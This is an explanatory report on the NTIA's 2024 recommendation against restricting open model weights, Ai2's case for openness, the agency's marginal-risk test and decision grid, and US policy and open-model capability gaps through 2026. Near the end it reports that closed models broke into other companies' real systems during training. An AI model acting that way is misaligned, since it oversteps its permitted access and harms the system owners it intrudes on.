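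Hugging Face also wanted to limit access to datasets that could be used to fine-tune a model for harmful purposes, as another layer of protection. The developers of StarCoder 2, another BigCode model, had removed known malware from its training data for a similar reason.

Published training methods can save a capable competitor work even without the data. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had used the design and training process of Meta's Llama models to train their own, with similar performance. Meta had published much about how it built Llama, but not the dataset.

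The cost of computing also limits how far openness helps competition. The American Civil Liberties Union and two other groups argued that open models would increase competition only if someone could host them at the necessary scale, which the large cloud companies had no obligation to do. Mozilla, which supported openness, warned that big companies have often profited from open-source work without contributing much to the communities that produced it.

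## What did the NTIA decide, and how much of Ai2's case did it accept?

On 30 July 2024 the NTIA advised the government not to restrict open model weights for now. In its press release, the NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as "embracing openness" while calling for active monitoring of powerful models. It concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

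This gave Ai2 most of what it wanted on weights, but much less on data and code.

### When does a risk count as marginal?

The NTIA counted a risk or benefit of public weights as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. It is greater for dual-use foundation models with public weights than for closed ones.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, such as search engines, or for AI models outside the executive order's definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
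3. It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those already released.

Suppose a developer plans to publish a 70-billion-parameter model that writes convincing phishing emails. The provider of a closed model could block requests for such emails, so the risk meets the first condition. But if a 7-billion-parameter model writes equally good emails, the risk fails the second. It also fails the third if criminals can already download a comparable large model. Keeping the new model's weights private would then prevent very little phishing.

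On a strict reading, the harm for which the NTIA had the best evidence fails the test's second condition. The agency found that open models had increased the marginal risk of fake intimate images and child abuse material, but the image models responsible were too small to meet the order's definition. The NTIA acknowledged that it was extrapolating from smaller models.

Timing is a bigger problem, because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released and may not be able to prove a model is dangerous until its weights are public. The NTIA's answer was to watch the best closed models, because it expected similar abilities to appear in open ones "within months or years".

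### Why did the NTIA choose monitoring?

The NTIA considered three policies: restricting weights, monitoring models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or actively promoting openness.

Restrictions could include a ban on publishing weights, export controls, compulsory staged release, or a government review of each model's licence. They might make it harder to misuse models trained on biological data. They might also stop rival countries from getting around US controls on advanced chips, since a country that downloads a finished model doesn't need the chips to train one. But they would slow research on safety and bias, and could push investment and talent abroad. If other countries kept publishing weights, the risks would remain.

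Promoting openness, for instance through subsidies or government purchasing, would burden developers least. The NTIA objected that this approach would leave officials less able to understand new risks or prepare for them.

Monitoring would give the government more time, but small companies might struggle with the reporting, and compulsory disclosures could expose trade secrets. The NTIA also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

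The agency wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with weapons than information already on the internet. Anyone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. The agency thought the largest near-term effect on cyberattacks might be in phishing and similar deception. It could not say whether open weights helped attackers more than defenders, or whether their risks outweighed their benefits overall.

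The NTIA argued that a ban would make these questions harder to answer, because researchers learn about models by studying open ones. This is a fair argument for waiting, but only if someone collects the evidence in the meantime.

### How would monitoring work?

The NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it, and act on the results. It wanted officials to standardise tests and audits and, where they had legal authority, to require them for some closed models, especially those ahead of the best open ones. It also wanted criteria for which dual-use foundation models to test before their developers published the weights, with the results made public as far as possible. For each risk, officials would choose indicators to track, set a threshold for each, and list possible responses.

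To evaluate the evidence, officials would measure what the NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it. They would also need a better way than counting parameters to identify dangerous models. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, beat its older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, but only the older model was large enough to meet the executive order's definition. The NTIA listed ten factors to consider, including training data, computing power, number of users and performance on particular tasks.

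The government would consider acting once a risk crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. It could ban public access to a model or allow access only through a hosted service. It could also leave the weights unrestricted and, for example, control dangerous materials or improve email filters. The NTIA suggested that export law might already allow some restrictions, but did not examine that authority in detail.

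### A worked example from the decision grid

In an appendix, the NTIA showed how officials might respond if AI made it easier for someone in the United States to build a weapon. The grid combines how much training a person needs when using the model with how easily they can get the materials. The numbers stand for these options:

- 0: do nothing;
- 1: restrict open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model;
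- 2: restrict specific materials;
- 3: add security controls when customers fine-tune closed models on certain data, such as biological data.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
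| Specialist supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One cell describes a person with a relevant master's degree who can buy the materials from a specialist supplier without legal restrictions. Experts would reach this cell by testing leading open and closed models, then judging what knowledge and equipment the person would still need. Officials could then choose between restricting the models and restricting the materials.

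If they choose to control the materials but only make suppliers track purchases, the case moves down one row and the options stay the same. If they require licences for buyers and sellers, it moves to the bottom row, where the recommendation is to do nothing more. Strict control of the materials could therefore allow the weights to stay public.

A later model might help a hobbyist do the same thing. The case would then move one column to the left, and the only option in the bottom row would be to restrict models, presumably because officials have already tightened the rules on materials as far as they can.

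The NTIA meant the grid as an illustration, not a policy proposal. The grid leaves out benefits, although the agency wanted officials to consider them when setting thresholds. It also shows how much training a person needs with the model's help, but not how much they needed before. Without that comparison, officials could restrict a model that had not reduced the training needed.

### What did Ai2 get?

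The NTIA agreed with much of what Ai2 had told the government in 2023. It left developers free to publish weights, and said open models help researchers outside large companies study safety, check for bias and reproduce results. It also supported public computing for research, which Farhadi had asked Congress to fund. The NTIA called the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme to share computing, data and software with researchers, a promising way to subsidise open models. But it noted that the proposed budget of $2.6 billion over six years was far less than the $7 billion or more Meta expected to spend on chips in 2024 alone.

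The agency also accepted part of the argument for data and code. It said weights, "along with data and source code", were critical to holding developers accountable, and recognised that outsiders can't do the most thorough testing with weights alone. It warned that open weights might make the AI industry look more competitive than it was if a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff.

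But the NTIA's recommendations were about weights. It did not advise developers to publish their training data, and it did not separately weigh the risks and benefits of doing so, although it had asked the public about those risks and benefits. In its fact sheet, the NTIA (2024) supported making "the key components of powerful AI models widely available" and called the resulting models "open-weight", whereas Farhadi's definition also counts training data as a key component.

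The NTIA suggested limiting access to datasets that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This probably wouldn't affect a general collection of web text like Dolma, but it sets a limit on full openness that Ai2 had not set in its 2023 statements. The NTIA took no position on copyright, which Ai2 saw as a major obstacle to publishing data, and pointed to the Copyright Office's separate inquiry.

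It is impossible to tell how much Ai2's comment influenced any of this. The NTIA listed Ai2 among seven developers that had released models with public weights, but none of the report's 286 endnotes cites a comment from Ai2. Officials may still have considered it, since the endnotes cite only about fifty commenters and the agency received 332 comments.

They do cite research from Ai2. One cites *RewardBench*, a 2024 paper led by Ai2's Nathan Lambert, to support the point that Llama 2's public weights had helped researchers study how to train models with human feedback. Another cites Lambert's article on DBRX for an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls by three quarters each year.

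### What happened to the recommendations?

The report was advice, so it created no rules on open weights for Trump to repeal when he revoked the executive order in January 2025.

The government did carry out some of the testing. In late 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The department renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. That September the centre published a comparison of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American models, including on cyber tasks. This was close to the comparison of open and closed models the NTIA had recommended. It is unclear whether any agency built the full set of risks, indicators and thresholds.

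In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the Trump administration moved towards promoting openness. The plan left the decision to publish weights to developers, but called for the government to create a supportive environment for open models and make computing power easier for academics and start-ups to obtain. It assigned the NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt open models. It still included monitoring, in the form of government testing of leading models for national security risks.

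In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and the chip company Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2 to build fully open models for science. About half came from the foundation. This went further towards Ai2's position than the NTIA had, because the government was paying for a project that would publish data and code as well as weights.

By mid-2026 the government was more worried about closed models that were good at hacking. In June Trump signed an executive order that allows officials to access certain models in the 30 days before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). In July the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the administration did not approve private companies' releases.

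In late July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, arguing that such restrictions could drive users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). On 4 August, administration officials presented a testing framework to AI companies. It asked developers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities to submit them voluntarily for testing before release, but exempted American open-weight models (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). Xinhua reported that the exempted models might face review later if their abilities jumped.

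The exemption makes some sense if open models trail closed ones, because officials can learn what to expect from tests of the closed models. But the NTIA had also wanted some models tested before their weights became public. The 2026 framework could miss an open-weight model with unusual abilities in biology, because its coverage depends on hacking performance. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders can't easily check the details.

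Open models were free from testing, but later that month the White House left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security, as Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

Lawyers were still debating how the government could restrict weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argued that export controls can still help after weights are published, but only at the right points in the supply chain. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considered it unclear whether weights are speech but recommended building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

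### How far behind are open models in 2026?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it put the best open-weight models about three months behind the best closed ones on average. In May 2026 it reported that the lag had averaged four months since January. These lags are much shorter than most of the 2024 estimates, though the methods differ.

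The lag is longer for hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found a similar gap of four to seven months. For a government worried about cyberattacks, these figures are a better guide than the general index to how much time it has to prepare.

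Benchmarks may understate the gap between open and closed models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. This advantage matters less if an attacker only needs a model to do one thing well.

Half a year is a short time, given what closed models can now do. Xinhua reported that by August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had broken into other companies' systems during training. These were real systems, though they may not have been well defended.

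If the lag in hacking ability stays the same, open-weight models could do this about half a year after the closed ones. Releasing the first such model would probably meet all three of the NTIA's conditions. A closed provider could cut off attackers, older technology could not do the same work by itself, and no open-weight model already available would be as capable. This is stronger evidence of marginal risk than the NTIA had in 2024. But it does not settle whether to restrict the weights, because defenders could use the same model to find and fix weaknesses.

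An American restriction might not prevent the release anyway. In 2024 the NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. But by October 2026, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the highest score of any open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index.

The evidence on biology is more reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This is evidence against placing those models in the column for the average person on the NTIA's grid. But open models have probably passed the mid-2025 level, and a trial with novices can't show how much a model would help someone with a biology degree.
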